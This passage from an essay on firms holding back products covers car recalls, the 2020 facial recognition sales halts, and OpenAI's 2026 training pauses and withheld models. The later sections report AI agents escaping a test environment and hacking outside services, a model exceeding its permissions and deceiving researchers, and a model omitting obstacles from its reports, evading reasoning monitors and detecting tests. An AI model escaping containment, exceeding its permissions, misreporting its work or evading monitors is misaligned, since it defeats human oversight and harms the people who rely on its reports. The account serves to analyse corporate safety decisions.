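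*The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) covers 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011, with one observation per make per year, 459 in total. After larger recalls, makes had fewer injuries and fewer recalls. Some of this may be chance, since an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one. But the improvement came partly through changes in the cars' reliability, which chance would not explain as easily.

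If firms do learn from recalls, the fall in share price after a recall overstates the cost to the company, unless investors have already accounted for better cars in the future. A company that never starts selling a dangerous product may miss some of this learning, because it has no customers to report problems.

### How customers judge the response

Marketing research on recalls began with an experiment by Siomkos and Kurzbard (1994), *The Hidden Crisis in Product-harm Crisis Management*, according to a review by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024). Participants read descriptions of a company with a harmful product, which varied the company's reputation, the reaction of outsiders such as the press, and the company's response. The company denied responsibility, recalled the product only when forced to, recalled it voluntarily, or made a "super effort" with generous compensation and a wide publicity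 campaign. Participants saw less danger in the company's products and were more willing to buy from it again when it recalled the product voluntarily or made the super effort. A good reputation and favourable outside reactions also helped.

Reputation also affects how people interpret a firm's response to a crisis. *Impact of Product-Harm Crises on Brand Equity* (Dawar and Pillutla, 2000) found that when a response was ambiguous, consumers gave the benefit of the doubt to firms they had high expectations of, and gave other firms less credit. A well-liked company can therefore get away with a weaker response than an unknown one, at least for a while. This complicates Klein and Leffler's theory, because a trusted firm may have the most to lose by behaving badly but may also be able to behave worse than other firms before its reputation suffers.

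People in an experiment can say they would buy a product without having to buy it. Van Heerde, Helsen and Dekimpe (2007) instead used sales data from an Australian crisis over Kraft peanut butter. Kraft lost ordinary sales, and its marketing became less effective at winning them back. Its customers responded more to what rivals did, while its own marketing took fewer sales from competing brands. A firm in this position has less effective advertising just when it most needs to win back customers. Johnson & Johnson's coupons avoided part of this problem because they reduced the risk of trying Tylenol again more directly than a commercial could.

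The experiments and the study by Chen, Ganesan and Liu seem to disagree about whether a voluntary recall helps the firm because they measure different things. An experimenter can tell every participant about the same defect and change only the firm's response, so the results show how people judge candour when they know what went wrong. Investors don't know what went wrong, so they guess from the firm's response. A prompt recall can therefore win customers' approval and lower the share price on the same day. Whether managers learn from this to hurry or to wait would depend on whether they care more about repeat sales or the next quarter's share price.

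### Products that nobody has bought yet

All of this research concerns products already on sale, so the samples leave out firms that cancelled a dangerous product while still developing it. Customers for an unreleased product see only that they can't have it, unlike consumers in the experiments, who could see what the company was protecting them from.

The closest evidence comes from research on delayed products. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) examined 101 announcements that a new product would be late and found an average abnormal return of minus 5.25 percent. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $525 million in market value. The worked example in the second section assumed that six months of extra testing would cost such a company only $50 million in profit.

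A delay for safety would probably cost less than the 5.25 percent. The sample covered late products in general, and investors who hear that a product is late may conclude that the engineers can't make it work. A firm that delays a working product because it is dangerous has to persuade investors that this is the real reason. Some investors might take the danger as evidence that the product is powerful, and a firm that knows this has a motive to exaggerate the danger.

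## Facial recognition: sales that technology firms stopped

Within four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced that they would not supply facial recognition software to American police. A Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd on 25 May, and mass protests had followed. No law required the companies to act. Most of the recalls described so far protected the firm's own customers. Here the customer was a police department, and the person at risk was someone the software might wrongly pick out as a suspect. That person couldn't punish the company by switching brands, so under the repeat-customer model the seller has little reason to care.

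### What the software did and how it failed

Facial recognition software turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database. In late 2017, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, became the first law enforcement agency known to use Amazon's version, Rekognition, according to the Daily Herald's *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*. Deputies could compare a suspect's photo with more than 300,000 jail mug shots, and ran over 1,000 searches in 2018. Amazon advised police to use a match only if it had a confidence score of 99 percent. The county's system didn't show deputies that score and always gave them five candidates, even when the matches were poor.

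*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had already tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo. According to Consumer Reports, IBM's program was wrong almost 35 percent of the time for women with darker skin and less than 1 percent of the time for men with lighter skin. Guessing sex is a different task from finding a face among mug shots, so these rates don't apply directly to police searches.

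In the same year, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran a test closer to police work, using Rekognition to compare members of Congress with mug shots. The software wrongly matched 28 of them. Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were people of colour, who made up only 20 percent of Congress, according to AI Business. Congress has 535 members, so the software wrongly matched about 10 percent of the members of colour and 4 percent of the rest. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80 percent confidence, the software's default setting, but the deputies in Oregon were using no threshold.

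In December 2019 the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 algorithms. Many of them falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, though some of the most accurate showed much smaller gaps. The tests did not include Amazon's Rekognition, which the company had declined to submit, saying that the test wouldn't work on its cloud-based system.

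Wrongful arrests were harder to document than error rates. Deputies in Washington County didn't have to record in arrest reports that they had used the software, and in 2019 they and local public defenders said nobody had yet challenged an arrest there over a mistaken match. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system they had bought from a specialist contractor wrongly linked him to a shoplifting video. The public learned of his case only in late June, two weeks after the three companies made their announcements. Crockford and Takei, two ACLU lawyers and campaigners, wrote that by May 2021 several Black men were known to have been falsely arrested.

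### What each company decided

| Company and date | What it withheld or stopped | For how long | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2018 | A general-purpose facial recognition service for cloud customers | Until it had worked through technical and policy questions | Uses in its own products |
| IBM, 8 June 2020 | Marketing, selling and updating "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | No end date | Support for existing clients |
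| Amazon, 10 June 2020 | Police use of its facial recognition | One year; in May 2021, "until further notice" | Use by groups that look for trafficking victims and missing children |
| Microsoft, 11 June 2020 | Sales to police departments in the United States | Until a national law exists | Sales to other customers |
| Facebook, November 2021 | Recognizing users in photos and videos | No end date | Face checks for identity and locked accounts |
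| Microsoft, June 2022 | Tools that guess emotion, sex or age from a face | No end date | Face matching for customers it approves |

Google never had facial recognition sales to stop. In a blog post mostly about eye disease, it announced that it had chosen not to sell the technology and noted that "some other companies" had chosen differently.

IBM went furthest, but it had started earlier than its announcement implied. A representative told Axios that the company had made the decisions over a period of months (*IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). IBM had removed facial recognition from its public programming interface in September 2019, according to a conference paper cited in Computer Weekly's *Technology firms come under scrutiny for ties to law enforcement*. The protests therefore seem to explain when IBM told Congress about its decision better than why it made the decision.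 IBM also left the scope of its exit unclear, because it didn't answer when AI Business asked what "general purpose" meant and whether it would still do custom work for police.

Amazon changed its mind much more abruptly. The ACLU and dozens of other groups asked it in May 2018 to stop selling to governments, and it refused. The two-paragraph statement it issued two years later mentioned neither racial bias nor the protests. The only reason it gave was that Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge" and might use the year to write rules.

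Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company wasn't selling facial recognition to American police departments at the time, so its 2020 pledge was a promise not to start. Microsoft had already turned down a Californian agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over, but had approved a deal to put the technology in an American prison. The pledge might have allowed the prison deal, since a prison isn't a police department.

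In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021) announced that Facebook would stop recognizing its own users in photos and delete the stored face data of more than a billion people. Pesenti, the head of AI at the parent company, Meta, cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules. He didn't mention that Facebook had recently paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over photo tagging under an Illinois law on biometric privacy. That law let users sue for damages without showing that anyone had been wrongly identified, so Facebook faced a legal risk that the sellers of police software mostly did not. The company also kept DeepFace, its underlying recognition model, as the researcher Kate Crawford, quoted in *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (2021), pointed out.

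### How much money was at stake

None of the companies published how much it gave up, but the available evidence suggests that the amounts were tiny by their standards. IBM's facial recognition business did not bring in significant revenue, according to CNBC reporting cited by The Express Tribune. Verdict argued that the business also had poor prospects, because IBM lacked its rivals' huge collections of images and the technology was becoming a commodity.

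The one useful price for Amazon comes from Washington County, Oregon, which paid about $700 to upload its first batch of mug shots and then about $7 a month for all its searches. If each of the roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States had paid $7 a month, Amazon would have earned about $1.5 million a year, roughly its revenue for two minutes in 2020. Big cities and federal agencies would have paid more, but even if the average agency had paid a hundred times as much, the total would have been about $150 million, or 0.04 percent of Amazon's 2020 revenue.

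The companies may have sacrificed more than their current sales, because the market might have grown. Amazon hoped to sell the system across the country, and one of its account executives had tried to introduce the programmer behind the Oregon system to a maker of police body cameras. Police departments that came for facial recognition might also have bought storage and other cloud services. But the companies could still sell police other products. Amazon's Ring doorbell business was working with more than 1,300 police departments, which could ask residents for video. In its letter to Congress, reproduced in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, IBM recommended body cameras and "modern data analytics techniques" for the police.

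Facebook earned nothing directly from recognizing faces, but more than a third of its daily users had switched the feature on. Blind users also lost a tool that told them which of their friends were in a photo. Dropping the feature therefore hurt Facebook mainly by making its product worse, but it also reduced the risk of further lawsuits. That risk was real, since Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the same feature.

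### What became of the promises

Amazon's halt was due to end in June 2021. On 10 May that year, 40 advocacy groups wrote to its current and incoming chief executives to demand a permanent ban, according to MIT Technology Review's *We could see federal regulation on face recognition* (2021). Eight days later Amazon extended the halt until further notice without explaining why, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

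By then the halt was narrower than it had first sounded. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of Amazon's terms of service for its article *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. A copy from 24 June 2020 didn't mention the halt, and from 26 June the terms limited it to criminal investigations. They also came to exempt searches for missing persons. In a 2022 document for shareholders, Amazon described a halt on police departments' use of the "face comparison feature" in criminal investigations, whereas its original announcement had referred to police use of its facial recognition.

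The narrower wording mattered in January 2024, when the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. The project, called Tyr, was meant to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and video. Rekognition can find a gun in a picture without comparing faces, so the project may not have involved facial recognition. Neither Amazon nor the department would say whether the FBI could use Rekognition's facial recognition feature, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. Amazon told Computer Weekly that it had not relaxed the halt, but did not make clear whether the halt covered federal agencies at all. AI Business had pointed out this gap in June 2020: Amazon promised to stop use by "police" after it had pitched Rekognition to the FBI and the immigration service.

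Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, claims in a British lawsuit that the company broke its promise by selling Rekognition's biometric services to police in the United Kingdom, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Amazon denies breaking the promise.

The wording of IBM's 2020 commitment also mattered. In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million (about $70 million) contract to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, with facial recognition for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its commitment because the system wasn't general-purpose and wasn't for mass surveillance. That may be literally true, but few readers of the 2020 letter would have expected it. The contract may have been worth more than the business IBM had given up.

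Microsoft restricted its facial recognition services but kept selling them. In 2022 it began to retire tools meant to read people's emotions, partly because scientists don't agree on what emotions are or whether faces reveal them. It also made customers apply for access to its face-matching service. In 2024 it barred American police departments from using the OpenAI models on its cloud for facial recognition.

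Meta returned to facial recognition in October 2024, testing it as a way to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people get back into locked accounts. This didn't clearly break its word, because Pesenti had listed fraud prevention and account recovery among the uses Meta still favoured, and S&P Global (2021) had read the announcement as leaving room for a return. Pesenti had also said Meta would keep exploring facial recognition for its "future computing platforms and devices".

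Congress never passed the law that Amazon and Microsoft had asked for. In May 2021 it didn't appear close to passing one, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. Nearly 20 cities had already banned government use of the technology by then. The bills introduced in Congress over the next few years also failed. Microsoft had tied its promise to a national law, so the promise has stayed in force, perhaps far longer than Smith expected.

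### The vendors that kept selling

Police were buying facial recognition from specialist companies long before Amazon began selling it. Georgetown University researchers found in 2016 that at least 52 state and local agencies had used a system built by a federal contractor or surveillance firm. The suppliers included NEC, Idemia and Cognitec, which are little known to the public.

NEC said in 2020 that it would keep serving American police. So did Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photos from websites and social networks so that police could search for people who had never been arrested. Clearview said it would work harder now that the big companies had left. It also claimed to have solved the problem of racial bias, but nobody had independently verified this. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that American police had run almost a million searches on its system.

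The halts therefore probably did little to reduce police use overall, and they may have pushed some departments towards a company with fewer scruples. Smith warned that if "all of the responsible companies" left the market to others, Black Americans wouldn't necessarily be better off. He was arguing for a law, which would bind Clearview too.

Amazon's exit may still have affected small departments. One programmer in Oregon had set up the county's system in under three weeks, with no special equipment and for almost no money. A traditional contractor's system was probably a bigger undertaking, so some sheriffs may have gone without facial recognition, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

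### Critics and defenders

Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future called Amazon's halt "nothing more than a public relations stunt" and thought Amazon wanted its own lawyers to help write the law. Amazon had lobbied against regulation of facial recognition, and Microsoft was backing a California bill that the ACLU believed would expand police use. On this reading, the firms halted sales to head off a stricter law, as in the earlier model of self-regulation.

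If so, Amazon should have resumed sales as the threat of a law faded. Instead, it made its pause indefinite in 2021, even though Congress had missed the deadline. This could be a sign of conviction, but Amazon also had reason to expect trouble if it resumed sales, since city bans were spreading, the 40 groups had just written their letter, and federal bills were still pending. At $7 a month, it was also losing very little by waiting.

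Defenders focus more on how the announcements affected the debate. Stephanie Hare, an independent researcher, said at a conference that technology companies drop unprofitable products all the time, "but they don't write to US Congress and make a political point about it". A sociologist on the same panel, who had studied facial recognition trials by London's police, wasn't sure of IBM's motives but thought it would now be harder to claim that regulating the technology was against innovation. By this reading, IBM's exit could matter even if it cost IBM nothing, because it weakened an argument that other vendors relied on.

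The companies' products also changed, largely because of outside pressure. Microsoft worked on its software after researchers exposed its errors. Deborah Raji, who helped run a later audit that included Rekognition, said that Amazon publicly dismissed the findings while investing millions in fixing the problems. If Raji is right, Amazon knew the criticism had merit well before it stopped selling to the police.

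The timing supports the critics' view of the motive. When Amazon acted in June 2020, the error rates had been public for two years and the federal test results for six months. The evidence of bias had barely changed since December 2019, but being seen to supply the police had become much more damaging to a company's reputation.

### Why these products were easy to give up

Visible injuries had made earlier withdrawals easier, but facial recognition had none. Error rates were public, but a wrongful arrest was hard to trace to the software when officers didn't record using it. The pressure that came from injuries in the Tylenol case came from the protests instead. They had begun over a death that didn't involve facial recognition, so they might just as easily have put no pressure on these companies.

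Almost everything else made it easy for the companies to stop. The sales brought in negligible revenue, no agency was threatening an order, and the companies could resume whenever they liked, since they kept the technology and mostly stopped selling it to one kind of buyer. AI developers have made similar choices about who may use a model.

Specialist vendors gained whatever business the big companies gave up. Among the big companies, competition encouraged restraint, because once IBM had announced its exit, Amazon and Microsoft would have had to explain why they were staying. IBM, which had little business left to lose, moved first and won more praise from the ACLU than the two that followed. In the car industry, by contrast, the first firm to announce a recall suffered the most.

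Senior executives made these decisions, and not always with their shareholders' support. In 2019 Amazon's shareholders had rejected a proposal, backed by employees, to limit government sales of Rekognition. Arvind Krishna had been IBM's chief executive for only two months when he wrote to Congress. Amazon was still defending its one-year halt in 2024, long after the protests had ended, but by then the halt covered only one feature of Rekognition in one kind of police work.

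## AI models held back by OpenAI, Google and Meta

The big technology firms lost little by refusing to sell facial recognition to the police. OpenAI risked more in 2026, when it twice paused training of its most advanced models and dropped the launch of a new flagship model. AI developers had held models back before, but those models brought in little or no money at the time.

### Earlier cases, from 2019 to 2024

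In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several plausible paragraphs. It published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already released their own copy by then, so withholding the original no longer kept the capability from anyone. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so the nine-month delay cost it almost no revenue.

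Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021 but kept it from the public, apart from a narrow test app in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly attracted millions of users. In December, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. LaMDA can't have become much safer in the ten weeks between ChatGPT's release and the Bard announcement, but Google now stood to lose far more by waiting. Dean's worry was reasonable, though, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after a Bard advertisement contained a factual error.

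Competition had less effect on Voice Engine, an OpenAI system that imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI previewed it in March 2024, two months after robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice had told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. It gave access to a small group of partners and said it was being cautious because of the potential for misuse, particularly in an election year. A year later it still hadn't made the system generally available, although start-ups such as ElevenLabs sold voice cloning throughout. Waiting was easier for OpenAI because it gave up only the cloning business and still used the same technology for the preset voices in its own products.

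### The August pause

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services.

OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), this pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models the company planned to release. Some other work continued under stricter controls. The public learned of the pause on 18 August, after it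 had ended.

By then OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next model. Under the Preparedness Framework, a set of rules OpenAI wrote for itself, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The framework then required stronger safeguards before OpenAI could proceed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. The delay counts as restraint because no law required it, but OpenAI would have broken its own published rules by not waiting.

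OpenAI also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. AFP reported in The Straits Times (*OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*) that this run would produce Astra. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had held back large runs for future versions of Astra. Astra went on sale six days after the big run restarted, which fits OpenAI's account better, so the hold probably delayed Astra's successors more than Astra itself.

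OpenAI had made a smaller pause earlier in the year. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company cut off its staff's access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI added monitoring and new tests, then restored limited access.

### Astra on sale, with its hacking abilities restricted

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the critical threshold, and on 3 September it began selling the model as GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got it first and other paying customers later. Only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

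The restriction affected a business OpenAI wanted to build. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was counting on defensive cybersecurity for much of its future income and had told its new head of revenue to concentrate on it. OpenAI also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. But OpenAI kept the rest of Astra's market, and the first sales came 27 days after the first warning.

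OpenAI justified the release partly with a new test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous top model, tried this in 56 percent of the tests when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best followed what people wanted.

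Within the month, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks at much higher rates than GPT-5.6 Sol, as AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. This differed from OpenAI's results, but both can be true because the tests put the models in different situations. Still, a buyer who had read only OpenAI's results would have been too confident in Astra.

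### The September pause

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models while it worked on its defences. It ended the pause on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after 11 days.

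In those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and mistakes and cut its models off from the internet. It said that using any of the escape routes without its monitors noticing would not have been trivial.

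Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate the safety of AI systems, had found several weaknesses of their own in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The pause applied to training and internal use, and OpenAI kept selling its models. It launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week after the pause began, going by the dates in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). In October it brought GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, according to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*.

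### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in October, and Gangwar writes that it was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what it had permission to do, or for how it reported its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task gets difficult. The model was less lazy than earlier ones. OpenAI had apparently made it more persistent, and it became more willing to go beyond its instructions.

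The press accounts were harsher. Moon (2026) put deception in the headline, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, and Gangwar reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Jain's phrase about how the model "communicates back to the user" could be a polite way of describing deception, or it could refer to something milder, such as a summary that leaves out a failed step.

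Both faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers. A business that gives an agent access to its files doesn't want it opening other applications or misreporting what it did. The decision therefore looks a lot like ordinary quality control, and under Klein and Leffler's model of repeat customers, even a firm that cared only about profit would have made it. The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that worked well for customers but endangered everyone else.

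### What changed before GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards.

The research environment was more secure by then, but it is less clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra had improved on the faults Jain described. OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This fault resembles OpenAI's second reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at getting past monitors that read a model's written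 reasoning, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been far better than GPT-6.1 Astra on both faults, but the comparisons thezvi quotes are with GPT-6 Astra. Without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI improved the model, or rule out that it fixed only part of the problem and accepted the rest.

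OpenAI also says it applied its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it released to outsiders that met its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems.

### What the delays cost

OpenAI has never published a dollar figure for any of this. In August it said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. In November it said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

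Even OpenAI's revenue is uncertain. On 29 September, Axios put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. The figure reported in mid-August was just over $40 billion. An increase of about three-quarters in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, OpenAI lost only the extra revenue that GPT-6.1 Astra would have brought in. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model with the same version number, also went on sale that autumn, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* carried its prices over to the next version. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a better Astra. If it would have raised OpenAI's total revenue by 5 percent, a number chosen only for illustration, the lost sales would be between about $90 million (17 days, with annual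 revenue of $40 billion) and $450 million (47 days, with annual revenue of $70 billion). That is at most about 0.6 percent of a year's revenue, compared with the 11 percent Merck gave up when it withdrew Vioxx.

Falling behind rivals could hurt a developer more than losing sales. The two training pauses total 25 days, and the August hold delayed the largest run by at least ten days, though some of that time may overlap. OpenAI used some of the time for security work it needed to do anyway. Only OpenAI's internal schedules could show how far the pauses delayed later models.

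OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, so an event study is impossible, and its funding talks are the nearest substitute. In late September Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By mid-November Bloomberg reported $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI had put off its public listing until the next year. The pauses may have contributed to the lower valuation, but so may the hacking incidents, stronger competition or ordinary bargaining. The $1.4 trillion was also an early target, not a price that investors had agreed to pay.

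| OpenAI's decision in 2026 | When it ended | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning after the July attack | After two weeks | Some research, under stricter controls |
| Hold on its largest training run | 28 August | Smaller training runs |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, from September | Access due to widen through Daybreak Blue | Sales of the model for other work |
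| Pause in training its most capable models, from 20 September | 1 October | Sales and launches of other models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, confirmed 28 September | Replaced on 17 November by GPT-6.2 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on everyone

On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It proposes two principles for the whole industry. The first is to limit how intelligent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman wrote in a post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence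 Control Question* (2026), that this was a high-level idea and that the details would matter a lot.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supplied some of the details in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki wants to measure progress by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

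log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A lower score means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent, assuming the company uses natural logarithms. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40 percent. A recent model scored 0.76, or 47 percent, and began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

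Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity score until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific goal. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that the proposal doesn't set an initial limit or a date.

OpenAI has already acted on one part of the plan by publishing its own scores, which Pachocki says give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. That was a real concession, and OpenAI made it without waiting for anyone else to go first. The September pause didn't depend on rivals either. But the limits depend on rivals because Pachocki asks for "common" limits, and according to the November statement, shared standards keep cautious developers from falling behind. OpenAI has not named a score at which it would stop alone. It says it "would rather never build superintelligence"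 than build it in a way that surrenders human control, but OpenAI itself would judge whether a particular system did that.

DuPont also wanted restrictions that bound its competitors, and it got them in the Montreal Protocol. Regulators could count tonnes of CFCs. Perplexity is harder to compare, because companies split text into tokens differently and test on different data. Pachocki's figures come from tests on OpenAI's internal code, which rivals can't use to test their own models. The score also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, notes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A limit on perplexity would hardly have slowed OpenAI in those years.

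Pachocki admits most of these problems. A rough measure could still be useful if pretraining is again the main source of progress, as OpenAI's 2026 scores suggest. But a common limit would disadvantage the first company to reach it most. Because the scores are so hard to compare, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is offering to give up a lead or asking others to give up theirs.

### Meta and Google

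Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, in effect using Meta's restraint to argue against imposing restraint on everyone. OpenAI, by contrast, used its September pause to argue for common rules. Firms that want to head off regulation have a motive to publicize such decisions, as the models of self-regulation predict. Meta's safety concerns may still have been real, but it is impossible to say how much the company gave up without knowing how long the delay lasted or what it changed.

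Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new top model, on 30 September and at first restricted who could use it, Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A company may restrict a first release for safety, to ration scarce computing power, or to find bugs with a few cooperative customers. The last two practices long predate worries about dangerous AI, so the restriction alone is not enough to count Argon as a case of restraint.

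### How far to trust the accounts

Most public information about these decisions comes from the companies. Their statements are good evidence that they made the decisions, since a false claim about a training pause would be risky when hundreds of employees know the truth. The statements are much weaker evidence of a company's motive, or of what it would have done without pressure.

OpenAI was under a lot of pressure when it confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. On the same day, it apologized to Australia for responding slowly after its models had accessed government websites without authorization, and the British institute published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra. The next day, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and AI executives met with President Trump. It was a convenient week for OpenAI to announce a safety decision. But the Journal had reported the decision first,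 which is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't stage the announcement, unless the company leaked the news itself.

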